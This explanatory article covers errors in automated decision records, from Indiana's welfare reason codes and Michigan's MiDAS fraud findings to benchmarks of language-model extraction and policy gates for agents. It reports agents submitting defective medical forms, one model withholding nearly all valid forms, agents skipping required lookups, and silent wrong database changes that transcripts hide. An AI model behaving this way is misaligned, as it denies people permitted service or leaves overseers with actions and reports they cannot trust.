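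After an interview, claimants received a form listing the kinds of documents they had to send. Staff scanned the documents into an electronic case file. If any were missing by the deadline, the agency refused or ended the benefit and gave its decision a three-digit reason code. The Indiana Supreme Court, in *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), lists six disputed codes, such as 309 for "Failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility" and 315 for "Failure to cooperate in verifying income". The claimant received a letter that contained the code and its standard phrase but did not identify the missing document.

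The condition was whether the claimant had failed to cooperate, but the agency inferred it from the absence of a document in the file. The claimants' lawyers identified four ways in which this inference could be wrong, which the Court of Appeals of Indiana, in *Perdue v. Murphy* (2010), sets out:

- The claimant sent the document on time, but the agency had no record of it.
- The agency asked for a document that it had no right to request.
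- The claimant sent a different document with the same information, and the agency did not accept it.
- The agency never properly asked for the document.

The first is a clear case of a misclassified condition, because the claimant cooperated but was recorded as not cooperating. The second is closer to a badly written rule. The claimant may really have withheld the document, but the agency should not have made the benefit depend on it.

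The Court of Appeals gives an estimate that 1.2% of documents remained "un-indexed", which probably means that staff had not matched them to a case. Even this low rate mattered because claimants had to send many documents. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation whose lawyers represented the claimants, put the number as high as 20 to 30 and noted that a single missing document led to rejection.

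If each document had an independent 1.2% chance of being lost, the chance of losing at least one of n documents would be 1 − 0.988ⁿ, or about 6% for five documents and 21% for 20. The real risk could have been lower, for example if documents sent together were also lost together, but it could also have been much higher. Wu and Meyer, citing a 2018 book by Virginia Eubanks, report about 11,000 unprocessed documents in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 lost ones by early 2009.

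One claimant, Sheila Perdue, had severe hearing loss. By her account, which the state did not contradict, she was on time for her telephone interview but had difficulty hearing the interviewer. She asked for an in-person interview, and the interviewer told her she could not have one. She then took her papers to a help centre, where nobody helped her with the forms, so she completed them as well as she could. The agency ended her benefits for "failure to cooperate".

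The courts also disagreed about which condition the law required. Federal food-stamp rules distinguish refusing to cooperate from failing to do so. A household that misses an interview has not refused one, and if there is any question whether a household refused or failed, the agency must not deny benefits for refusal and must offer help. The trial court and the Court of Appeals concluded that Indiana could deny applications only for refusal. The Supreme Court held that the agency could also deny an application for failure to complete the process, as long as the agency had given all the help it owed.

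The agency must deny the application immediately after a refusal, but it can leave the application open after a failure. A reason code that merges the two conditions would therefore hide a legal difference.

The Supreme Court ruled for the claimants on the denial letters. It found that the standard phrases violated the constitutional right to due process because people could not learn the precise reason for a denial or judge whether it was accurate. Drawing on earlier cases, the court reasoned that many mistakes go uncorrected if the agency does not explain its decisions. A claimant with code 309 received a letter that was valid in form but almost useless for finding the error.

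By the time of this ruling, Indiana had ended IBM's contract and given eligibility decisions back to local offices. The agency had told the Court of Appeals that it no longer used the "failure to cooperate" code, but it had not formally committed to never using it again.

Wu and Meyer estimated the effect of the whole system by comparing counties that had it with counties that did not. After a year, the system had reduced enrolment by 15% in SNAP, 24% in TANF and 4% in Medicaid. The people who lost benefits at renewal tended to be needier, with lower earlier incomes and more disability, so the system was not mainly removing people who could do without help. But these estimates include people who gave up after unanswered calls or could not find their papers, and do not show how many of the reason codes were false.

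### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In Michigan, false findings of fraud have been counted. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, at a cost that Courthouse News puts at $47 million. MiDAS was also rule-based, and one of its tasks was to decide whether people who had claimed unemployment benefits had committed fraud.

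In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the federal court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how MiDAS automatically searched claimants' records for discrepancies, flagged the claims in which it found them, generated a questionnaire for the claimant, and decided the case. According to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the software used logic trees, which are chains of fixed if-then rules. If a claimant did not return the questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers, the software made a finding of fraud.

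According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), claimants had ten days to respond, and no human took part in MiDAS's fraud decisions between October 2013 and August 2015. After a finding of fraud, MiDAS imposed penalties of up to four times the benefits received. It also began taking money from wages and tax refunds without first giving the claimant a hearing.

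In MiDAS, the condition was whether the claimant had committed fraud, and the evidence was often just a discrepancy and a missing reply. Honest claimants could produce both as well as dishonest ones, for example if an employer entered the wrong leaving date and the questionnaire went to an old address. MiDAS treated an unanswered question as a confession, which is an extreme case of recording an unverified condition as established.

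Michigan's Auditor General later reviewed more than 22,000 MiDAS fraud findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. Courthouse News, reporting on a state review of the same period, gives the same percentage and counts at least 20,000 wrongly accused claimants. The 93% refers only to cases in which MiDAS had found fraud, so it is not the error rate for all claims and doesn't show how many fraudulent claims the software missed.

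MiDAS misread a condition, although it worked as its designers intended and one could reasonably blame a badly written rule instead. It had two rules: one inferred fraud from a missing reply or a particular answer, and the other penalised people for fraud. The first rule was bad, and it supplied the second with a false condition. In 93% of the reviewed cases, correcting that condition in the record and rerunning only the second rule would have removed the penalty.

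Because MiDAS followed fixed rules, it repeated the same faulty inference whenever a claimant's answers fitted the pattern. The error rate therefore shows how much harm one faulty inference can do when no person checks the result. It does not help predict how often a language model would misread a claimant's letter.

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. In a 2017 settlement of a federal lawsuit, the state agreed to suspend such decisions and review earlier cases individually. An earlier opinion in the Cahoo litigation (*Cahoo v. SAS Inst* on vLex) also mentions a settlement that suspended the collection of money from claimants. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists a $20 million outcome in 2024 for another case, *Bauserman v. Michigan UIA*.

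In 2023, a federal appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors in the Cahoo case because the remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law.

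## How often is a valid record wrong?

The 93% in Michigan came from a review of real decisions. For language models, most available figures come from *benchmarks*, which are sets of prepared inputs with known correct answers. In these tests, the share of valid records that contain an error ranges from less than a tenth to almost all, depending on the model, the task and how strictly researchers score the answers.

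### 300 restaurant orders

OrderBench, Li's restaurant-ordering benchmark, is one of the tests closest to the benefit office's task. Its imaginary restaurant sells seven items, each with its own sizes, permitted changes, allergens and dietary labels. A model turns a customer's request into a record of the items, any allergy or diet the customer mentions, and a status of `accepted`, `needs_clarification` or `rejected_safety`.

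The 300 requests fall into ten categories of 30. Four categories contain orders the restaurant must not carry out as written, because of an allergy, a diet, an item not on the menu or a change the kitchen does not offer. In a fifth category, customers with allergies place orders that are safe for them. The other five cover simple orders, quantities and sizes, negations such as leaving out the onion, changes to only one of several items, and changes to several items at once.

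Li tested four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model processed every request twice, for a total of 2,400 calls. In prompt-only mode, the prompt included the schema and asked for JSON. Schema mode used the same prompt, but the hosting service also enforced the schema.

Li's two main measures are:

- *Semantic success*: for an order that the restaurant should accept, the status, items, quantities, sizes, changes, special instructions and dietary constraints must all match the answer key exactly. For an order that it should stop, the status and constraints must match, and the list of items must be empty.
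- *Unsafe acceptance*: the model writes `accepted` on an order that the restaurant must not carry out, because it conflicts with an allergy or diet or includes something the restaurant does not offer.

The number in each model's name below gives its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Mode | Valid | Semantic success | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | Prompt only | 100% | 83.0% | 0.3% |
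| | Schema | 100% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B (Alibaba) | Prompt only | 100% | 31.3% | 15.0% |
| | Schema | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | Prompt only | 68.7% | 31.7% | 13.3% |
| | Schema | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B (Google) | Prompt only | 91.7% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| | Schema | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

In schema mode, all 1,200 records were valid, so a validator could not have told the best model from the worst. Gemma got six orders completely right and unsafely accepted 125.

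These three misread orders all fit the schema:

| Customer's request | Correct record | Model's record |
|---|---|---|
| "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries." | Rejected for safety | Qwen3 accepts fries with cheese sauce |
| "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado." | One bowl with avocado, one without | Qwen3 orders two bowls with avocado |
| "I'm allergic to peanuts. Get me satay noodles." | Rejected for safety | Gemma accepts the noodles |

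### Harmless errors under exact matching

Semantic success also penalises harmless errors. If a model leaves out a default size, the order counts as a failure even if the kitchen would cook the right dish.

GPT-OSS had its lowest score on dietary conflicts, where it succeeded on only 11 of 30 orders in schema mode. But it accepted none of them unsafely, and it wrote the wrong status on only four of all 300 orders. So at least 15 of its 19 failures in this category had the right status and an error elsewhere, perhaps in how the record described the customer's diet. The restaurant would still have stopped those orders.

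Qwen3 failed 60% of the *simple* orders. A model of this size probably didn't misunderstand that many plain requests, so many of these failures may also be mistakes about how to fill in the record.

Unsafe acceptance is a better guide to serious harm, but it leaves out errors that customers would care about. GPT-OSS succeeded on 23 of 30 negated orders in prompt-only mode and 19 in schema mode. If a customer asked for no onion and got onion, the order would count as a failure but not as an unsafe acceptance. The rate of errors that matter is therefore probably between the failure rate and the unsafe acceptance rate.

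### Facts from articles, scans and meetings

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on a wider range of sources. In one example, a model receives encyclopedia passages about two film directors and has to record their names and nationalities, whether the nationalities match, and its reasoning.

The main score, *value accuracy*, is the share of fields in the answer key whose values are matched exactly. The averages give more weight to records with complex schemas. The table shows the model with the highest value accuracy for each source.

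| Source | Best model | Valid records | Value accuracy | Records with every value right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 text records | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| 209 image records | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| 115 audio records | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | At most 0.9% |

The models received all three sources as text, with software-generated transcripts of the scanned pages and transcripts of the meetings. The lower scores on images and audio therefore do not measure how well the models process images or sound. Singh and colleagues attribute the lower audio scores mainly to the source being longer.

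GPT-5.4's records fitted the schema most reliably on text, where 99.97% were valid. Only 48.6% were right in every field, so about half of the valid records had at least one mismatch.

Some of these mismatches are harmless. "United States" scores zero if the answer key has "American", and a correct list scores zero if its items are in a different order. The film-director schema also has a free-text field for the reasoning, and by the definition of value accuracy, a model gets credit for that field only if it uses the same words as the key. With partial credit for shared words, GPT-5.4's score on text rises from 82.5% to 88.7%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's score on audio almost doubles, to 46.4%.

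Other mismatches are real misreadings. In one meeting, the participants gave the target market's age as 15 to 35, and a model recorded 25 to 35.

Where possible, Singh and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, because companies often run extraction this way to save time and money. This may have lowered the stronger models' scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.9% on text, slightly below Qwen3.5-35B, a much smaller model that anyone can download.

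### Six programs for office work

In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, on five office tasks. They connected the model to six Python programs. Five used the software libraries PydanticAI, LangGraph, DSPy, CrewAI and Agno, and the sixth used OpenAI's interface directly. Each program processed 300 different inputs three times, producing 5,400 results in total.

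Of these, 3,691 were valid. An automatic scorer flagged 1,290 of the valid results, or 35%, as possibly wrong:

| Task | Valid results | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about company policy | 609 | 370 | 61% |
| Extracting data from invoices and complaints | 1,194 | 642 | 54% |
| Routing support requests | 551 | 175 | 32% |
| Writing database queries | 600 | 94 | 16% |
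| Summarising reports | 737 | 9 | 1% |

The scorer flagged 35% of valid results for scoring below 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is not yet an error rate, because a single disputed field or citation can be enough to flag a result, and people have not yet reviewed the flagged results. If invalid results scored zero, as the published averages suggest, the valid ones averaged about 0.93 and the flagged ones about 0.8, so most flagged results would be partly right.

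PydanticAI, LangGraph and DSPy produced valid results almost every time, whereas the other three programs did so only 33–39% of the time. The valid results were about equally accurate across all six programs, since dividing each program's average score by its share of valid results gives between 0.91 and 0.95.

The low validity may also have had a technical cause. Each input ran three times, and on three of the five tasks, the program without a library produced valid results exactly one-third of the time. This would fit an interruption that spoiled two of the three runs. In a small follow-up test, the same program produced valid results every time.

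### What do schema checks mostly reject?

Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, examined the records that fail. Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models answered questions about encyclopedia articles and company finances. The prompt described the schema, and nothing enforced it during generation. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed the check:

| Reason for failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
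| Markdown wrapping | 60.5% |
| Text or list too long or too short | 23.4% |
| Identifier in the wrong pattern | 11.2% |
| Copy of the schema instead of a record | 3.4% |
| Explanatory text before the record | 0.8% |
| Value not on the allowed list | 0.7% |
| Unreadable JSON | 0.1% |

The models had put their JSON between triple backticks, which mark a block of code in the text-formatting language Markdown, so the validator could not read it. When Verma removed the backticks, 48.0% of these records passed, and almost all of the others had a field that was too long.

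The 60.5% mostly reflects one model. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 66% of its attempts and accounted for 878 of the 1,126 failures. Among the other eight models, wrapping caused only 41 of 248 failures, or 17%. Stronger models failed less often, at 4.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.5% to 5.3% for the three versions of GPT-5.6.

Most of these failures are weak evidence of whether the model interpreted its source correctly. A schema check can even reject a value that is faithful to the source. One GPT-5.6 model turned a street address into the identifier `888_7th_avenue`, which failed because identifiers had to begin with a letter.

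Only eight failures involved a value outside the allowed list, like the benefit office's `notice_late`. Verma did not check whether the accepted records were true. But if models rarely pick an unlisted value, an office will rarely get that kind of warning about a misread letter.

### Does enforcing a schema change the errors of meaning?

The effect of enforcement depends on the model and the task. It can raise or lower accuracy by tens of percentage points in very small models, but usually changes it by only a few points in the larger models tested so far. The table shows the share of correct answers or values in each test.

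| Model | Test | Not enforced | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Chavan's 14 tasks | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ray's calendar entries | 91.5% | 48.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | OrderBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ray's puzzles | 39.0% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OrderBench | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | OrderBench | 31.3% | 30.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | OrderBench | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Singh and colleagues' audio records | 23.7% | 27.0% |
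| GPT-5.4 | Singh and colleagues' audio records | 18.0% | 17.3% |

**Small models.** Ray defines the *constraint tax* as a model's accuracy without the constraint minus its accuracy with it, or zero if the constraint helps.

Besides the calendar test, he gave short puzzles, such as counting the balls left in a box, to three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share with the right answer fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

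Some of that loss would not have mattered to a user, because many of the right answers had been in records that software could not read. The share of outputs that were both usable and right barely changed, from 12.0% to 11.0%. In this test, enforcement mainly turned visible failures into hidden ones, raising the share of outputs that were valid but wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%.

The loss of accuracy was clearer on puzzles where the models had to track who ended up with an object after several swaps. Almost all the records were already valid without enforcement, but accuracy still fell from 29.0% to 16.5% with it.

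Chavan found the opposite. The constraint improved four of his five small models, and the fifth already had a perfect score. His tasks were mostly easy, such as copying details from a business card, and format was the main difficulty. Ray's puzzles required some reasoning, and the schema left no room for it. This probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it, because one of Ray's models, SmolLM2, also improved under the constraint.

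Enforcement can also make a small model too likely to pick an option when none is suitable. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gave three Qwen3 models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) requests in English and Korean. For each request, the model had to pick one of ten software tools or answer `None` if no tool was suitable.

The constraint allowed all eleven answers, including `None`. It helped every model in both languages when one of the tools was suitable. When the right answer was `None`, the constraint clearly lowered accuracy in four of the six model-language combinations, by as much as 29.5 points, and never clearly raised it. A small model in a benefit office might shift away from `unknown` in the same way.

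Among medium-sized models, size alone does not predict the effect of enforcement. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B but by 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size. On OrderBench, Llama-3.1-8B gained 4.3 points, although chance could explain this. To know how a constraint affects its records, an organisation therefore has to test its own model on its own task.

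**Large models.** Singh and colleagues enforced the schema for three hosted models on the audio records. Because invalid records score zero in their benchmark, value accuracy can rise just because more records are valid. Dividing it by the share of valid records roughly removes this effect:

| Model | Valid, not enforced | Valid, enforced | Accuracy within valid records, not enforced | Accuracy within valid records, enforced |
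|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 27.6% | 28.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 24.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 20.7% | 21.4% |

Enforcement changed how many records were valid, oddly reducing the number for GPT-5.4, but it barely changed the accuracy of the values within valid records.

*The Format Tax* (2026) supports a similar conclusion. Every open-weight model it tested became worse at reasoning and writing when required to produce structured output, while recent closed-weight models mostly did not. According to Lee, asking for JSON in the prompt lowered scores in that paper by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6.

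This resistance may not hold on harder tasks. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 5.3 points lower on problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, when it had to give structured output. Reading a letter is a very different task, but a long case file with conflicting dates could also be close to the limit of what a strong model can handle.

### The strongest models of 2026

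Newer models still make errors in extraction. In *ExtractBench Pro* (2026), a test on difficult documents, Claude Opus 5.5 extracted 61% of the documents perfectly, GPT-6 Astra 59%, and LlamaExtract, a commercial extraction service, 56%. The first two worked as coding agents, meaning they could write their own programs to process a document.

Claude Opus 5.5 did much better on individual values, with an F1 score of 93.1%. But a low error rate per item adds up, as it did with the lost documents in Indiana. If 99% of values are right and errors are independent, 96% of records with four values are entirely right, but only 61% of records with 50 values are.

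Results on other tasks vary widely. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested models on 18 research articles about how calcium binds to proteins. Over five runs, GPT-5.5 was 94–97% accurate and Claude Opus 4.7 was 89–93% accurate. The context of a measurement was harder to extract than the measured number. Conditions such as `good_cause` also depend on context, so they may be harder for a model than dates or amounts.

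In *CroissantMiner* (2026), models had to fill in standard descriptions of machine-learning datasets. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.699 out of 1 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.665. These scores can't be converted directly into error rates because some fields require several paragraphs, and a good answer in those fields can differ from the reference.

These tests suggest that the strongest models still produce some false records. But none of the tests used the newest models to read conditions in letters about benefits or allergies, so they do not give an error rate for decisions of that kind.

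### Why are benchmark rates not deployment rates?

Benchmark designers deliberately include many difficult cases. In OrderBench, every unsafe acceptance came from five categories that make up half of the test's 300 orders. Four contain orders the restaurant should stop, and the fifth contains safe orders from customers with allergies. Qwen3 in schema mode unsafely accepted 43 of these 150 orders (29%), or 14.3% of all 300.

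If only 2% of a real restaurant's orders were of these kinds, and Qwen3 handled them as badly as in the benchmark, it would unsafely accept about 6 in every 1,000 orders instead of 143. The risk to a customer with an allergy would be the same as in the benchmark, so a low overall rate could hide a serious danger to a small group.

Real inputs can also be harder than test inputs. Li generated the restaurant requests from templates, while real customers misspell words, change their minds and leave things out. Singh and colleagues used accurate meeting transcripts, and note that automatic speech recognition would probably introduce more errors.

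The rate also depends on the set-up, such as the prompt, the menu or the time allowed. *ExtractBench Pro* normally lets slow systems finish. When it applied a 30-minute limit to the same saved outputs, Claude Opus 5.5's share of perfect documents fell from 61% to 51%.

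## Which misreadings can domain rules catch?

A domain rule can catch a misread condition when other information conflicts with the misreading. Some rules only compare the fields of a record. Others look up a value in a catalogue, check the fact itself in a database, or test a proposed action against policy and current data. Li, whose restaurant test produced many valid but wrong orders, recommends adding such a check after schema validation.

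### Consistency between fields

The only information a consistency rule needs from outside the record is which combinations are impossible. For example, the benefit office's rule against combining `refused` with a late notice catches the error when the model correctly records the notice as late but picks the wrong reason.

Suppose another claimant writes, "I was in hospital that day." The model correctly records that her notice came in time but wrongly records that she refused. The rule must accept this record, because a claimant who really refused would have the same one.

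In the earlier count, the office's model wrote 1,000 valid records under constrained decoding, and 70 were wrong. If the new rule catches 21 of these and rejects no correct record, the office accepts 979 records, of which 49 are wrong. The error rate falls from 7.0% to 5.0%.

Real rules often reject some correct records too. Let w be the share of records that are wrong before the rule, c the share of wrong records it catches, and f the share of correct records it rejects. The error rate among accepted records is then:

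w(1 − c) / [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − f)]

The rule lowers the error rate whenever c is greater than f. In the office, w is 0.07, c is 0.3 and f is 0. If f were 0.1, the rule would also reject 93 correct records, and the error rate would be 49 in 886, or 5.5%. That is still an improvement, but a clerk would have to check 114 rejected records to find 21 errors.

Medical forms offer many more fields to compare. In the United States, health insurers often require *prior authorisation*, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing a test or treatment. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report to the US Congress, notes that states, insurers and doctors already use AI and rule-based software in this process for Medicaid, and that there are concerns about incorrect denials.

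Arora and Liu (2026), in *AutoOnboarder*, tested agents that fill in these forms for genetic sequencing, using invented patients. Their main test set has 180 cases. In 39, the agent should submit the form. The other 141 contain one of 23 kinds of defect, and the agent should stop and report the problem. These are some of the defects:

| Defect | Cases | What a check has to compare |
|---|---|---|
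| Specimen collected before the patient was born | 6 | Two dates in the record |
| Insured parent born after the patient, or implausibly close in age | 9 | Two dates of birth |
| Recorded sex contradicts the clinical note | 8 | A field and the note |
| Specimen collected before an earlier test that the note describes | 8 | A date and the note |
| Broad sequencing ordered when a test of one gene should come next | 8 | The order, the note and medical knowledge |

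Ordinary code can compare the dates in the record. The 24 contradictions with the clinical note are harder to catch because a person or a model has to read the note first. If a model copies the patient's sex from the note into a new field, code can compare it with the existing field, but the result depends on whether the model read the note correctly. If the doctor made the same mistake in both places, comparing them won't reveal it.

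Agents do not reliably make these comparisons by themselves. Arora and Liu built on an earlier study by Nie, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Halt*, which had agents submit forms through a simulated insurer's website. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never withheld a defective form, though Gemini 3 Pro identified 91% of the problems when the researchers asked it directly, without the website.

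Arora and Liu saw the opposite failure in Gemini 3.5 Flash, which withheld 38 of the 39 valid forms. A rule in the submission software would apply the same test to every form, no matter how cautious the agent was.

### Lookup in a catalogue

A catalogue lists what exists in a domain, such as the dishes a restaurant sells and their ingredients. If an order lists satay noodles and notes that the customer has a peanut allergy, a program can look up the noodles, find peanuts in the ingredients and stop the order. This catches the error when a model records the allergy correctly but wrongly marks the order as safe.

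If the model leaves out the allergy, the catalogue check must accept the order, because it looks like one from a customer who can eat peanuts. Similarly, the check would reject a size the restaurant does not sell, but accept a large portion when the customer asked for a small one.

A catalogue check is possible only if someone has written the catalogue. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) provides an example involving argument graphs, diagrams of how statements in a text support or attack each other. The paper uses 112 short texts for which people had already drawn the correct graph.

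In one experiment, Bąba and Chudziak inserted 404 defects into copies of these graphs, one at a time. Some graphs lost a required field, for instance, and in others the statements supported each other in a circle. A deterministic validator, a program that always gives the same result on the same input, caught all 404. This was guaranteed, because they inserted only kinds of defect that the validator tests for.

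They also gave the graphs to a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, to review. It did nearly as well as the validator on the defects, catching between 93% and 100% of each kind in all three attempts. But it also flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%), and its verdict on 6.2% of the correct graphs changed between identical requests. It typically took almost three seconds per graph, while the validator took about a millisecond. The validator is clearly the better check for questions of form that code can settle, but these results do not show how well a model can judge meaning.

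In another experiment, the model added details to the correct graphs. The schema listed the allowed values for several fields, and the model never used any others. But the schema accepted any text for an argument's *scheme*, which is its general type, such as an appeal to expert opinion. The only constraint on that field was an informal instruction to use an established taxonomy.

In 24 of the 112 graphs (21%), the model entered at least one scheme that does not exist in the taxonomy. One was `undercutter_argument`, a different theory's term for a kind of attack. The validator had no list to check these labels against, and the reviewer had no criterion for judging them, so neither could detect the errors.

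Checking against a catalogue of schemes would have caught all of these labels. It would still miss an appeal to expert opinion recorded as an argument from analogy, because both schemes are in the catalogue.

### Lookup of the fact itself

Sometimes an organisation already has a fact in a database, so its software does not need to use a model to find it. The benefit office's calendar contains the appointment date, and its attendance register shows who came. If the software takes `appointment_date` and `attended` from these records, the model cannot misread them. The model then only has to determine the reason for the absence.

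*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz et al., 2026) describes a customer who asks a clinic's booking assistant for an appointment, gives her customer number and mentions that she is a Gold member, which affects the price. Almost every agent calculated the price without looking up her membership. If she is a Gold member, the price is right and nobody notices the omission.

A lookup in the membership register would catch a false claim to be a Gold member. But if the model miscopies the customer number, and the wrong number belongs to someone else who is a Gold member, the lookup would find a Gold membership and the check would have to accept the claim. A lookup would also repeat any mistake the clinic's staff made when they registered the customer.

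Rabinovich and colleagues use the term *near-miss* for a case where an agent skips a required lookup but still reaches the right result. To count near-misses, they ran six models on 50 simulated airline tasks, four times each. Whenever an agent changed the database, their software identified the facts that the airline's policy required the agent to look up. It then searched the agent's earlier steps for a lookup that would have provided those facts.

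Depending on the model, 8–17% of the runs that changed the database were near-misses. The most common failure was moving a passenger to a flight without checking that it was available. Some agents also used the payment method from the original booking without checking that it was still valid.

The software's findings exactly matched one researcher's labels on about 400 runs, but the team tested it only on airline tasks. A benchmark that checks only whether the final database is correct would count every near-miss as a success.

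That success may not last when someone deliberately gives the system false information. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports that in April 2026 attackers took over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts because Meta's AI-assisted recovery process did not check that the email addresses they supplied belonged to the accounts.

### A gate on the proposed action

A gate can use a lookup and the organisation's policy to test an action just before the software carries it out. Many designers put gates at the steps that change a database, since mistakes there are especially damaging. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that each additional deviation in such a step reduced an agent's odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and up to 96% on retail tasks.

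Suppose an airline allows passengers to cancel within 24 hours of booking, or later if the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class or the passenger has insurance. It never allows them to cancel a flight that they have already taken. A simple gate could look like this:

```python
def may_cancel(reservation_id, now):
    booking = database.get_reservation(reservation_id)
    if booking.already_flown:
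        return False
    return (
        now - booking.made_at < timedelta(hours=24)
        or booking.cancelled_by_airline
        or booking.cabin == "business"
        or booking.insured
    )
```

The function receives only a reservation number and the current time, not anything else the customer said. If a customer falsely claims to have booked this morning and the agent believes her, the gate still reads the real booking time and blocks the cancellation.

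Now suppose the insurance covers only the passenger's own illness. A passenger writes, "My sister is ill," and the agent records the passenger as ill. The database shows that the passenger has insurance, but it contains nothing about anyone's health. The gate must therefore allow the cancellation, as it would if the passenger really were ill.

### Silent errors in airline bookings

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates on a benchmark with 50 airline tasks. The airline's policy exists only as a written document, and the booking software accepts any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and attempted each task five times.

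In 78% of the failures the researchers observed, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. An employee who read only the transcript could easily have concluded that the agent had done its job.

The researchers then added four gates, which could read the database but not change it. If a gate blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could try something else. Successful runs rose from 74 of 250 (29.6%) to 105 (42.0%). When the researchers repeated the test with 15 new runs per task, the success rate rose by almost the same amount, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

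The improvement came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks on all five attempts, up from 8%.

The gates still left most of the problem unsolved. If the 78% applies to the 176 failures in the main test, about 137 were silent, but the gates added only 31 successes. Reddy and colleagues do not separate misread conditions from cases where the agent knew the facts but ignored the policy, so the results do not show how many misreadings the gates caught.

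The gates varied greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as justified if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the action:

| Gate | Actions blocked | Justified |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation does not qualify for cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Agent has not read the record it wants to change | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Change breaks the baggage rules | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Change alters the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

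The baggage gate was almost always wrong, although it was as deterministic as the others. In a test with five gates, removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate, while removing any other gate raised it slightly. An organisation that adds many rules without testing each one may therefore make its system worse.

The cancellation gate was most useful on the task where the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation. With the gates, the agent handled it correctly in all 16 runs across several set-ups. Without them, it succeeded at most once in 16. A stronger instruction to follow the policy probably would not have helped, because the agent was wrong about the facts.

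Blocking a wrong action does not ensure that the agent finds the right one. On another task, the agent kept running into the same rejection from a gate and failed all five attempts.

Gates may also help stronger models. With GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, and the gates blocked something in 43 of 250 runs. But this test was run only once, and the true gain could plausibly be close to zero.

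The gates did not help in a retail test where the shop's own software already blocked most forbidden actions. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. This drop could be due to chance, although a bug in one gate also blocked some valid actions.

Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the same policy that the benchmark tests, and they did not try the gates on new tasks. They also did not test whether the agent improved because of the block or because the message explained what was wrong.

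If a gate crashed, the software let the action through so that a bug would not block legitimate requests. This design choice might not suit other organisations. A benefit office that is about to stop someone's payment, for example, might prefer to wait for a clerk.

### Turning written policy into code

Writing gates by hand takes time, and many organisations have long policy documents. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, use language models to write the gates in advance, in a system called ToolGuard. It works as follows:

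1. A model reads the policy and links each rule to the actions that it restricts. For each rule, it also writes examples of requests that comply with the rule or break it.
2. A model turns these examples into software tests.
3. A model writes a guard for each kind of action and revises it until it passes all the tests or reaches a limit on the number of attempts.
4. When an agent later tries to carry out an action, the guard runs first. If the action breaks a rule, the guard blocks it and sends the agent an explanation.

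A model can misread the policy in the first step, just as it can misread a letter. GPT-4o, one of the best models at this step, found 77% of the passages that people had linked to the airline's actions. If the model misses a rule, that rule may have no guard, and the tests will not reveal the gap because they are based on the same reading. Zwerdling and colleagues point out that an expert can remove an irrelevant passage more easily than find a missing one.

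The guards also contained errors. The researchers wrote 61 tests for the six actions that change the airline's database. The best guards passed 82% of these tests on average when people had linked the rules to the actions, and 75% when GPT-4o had.

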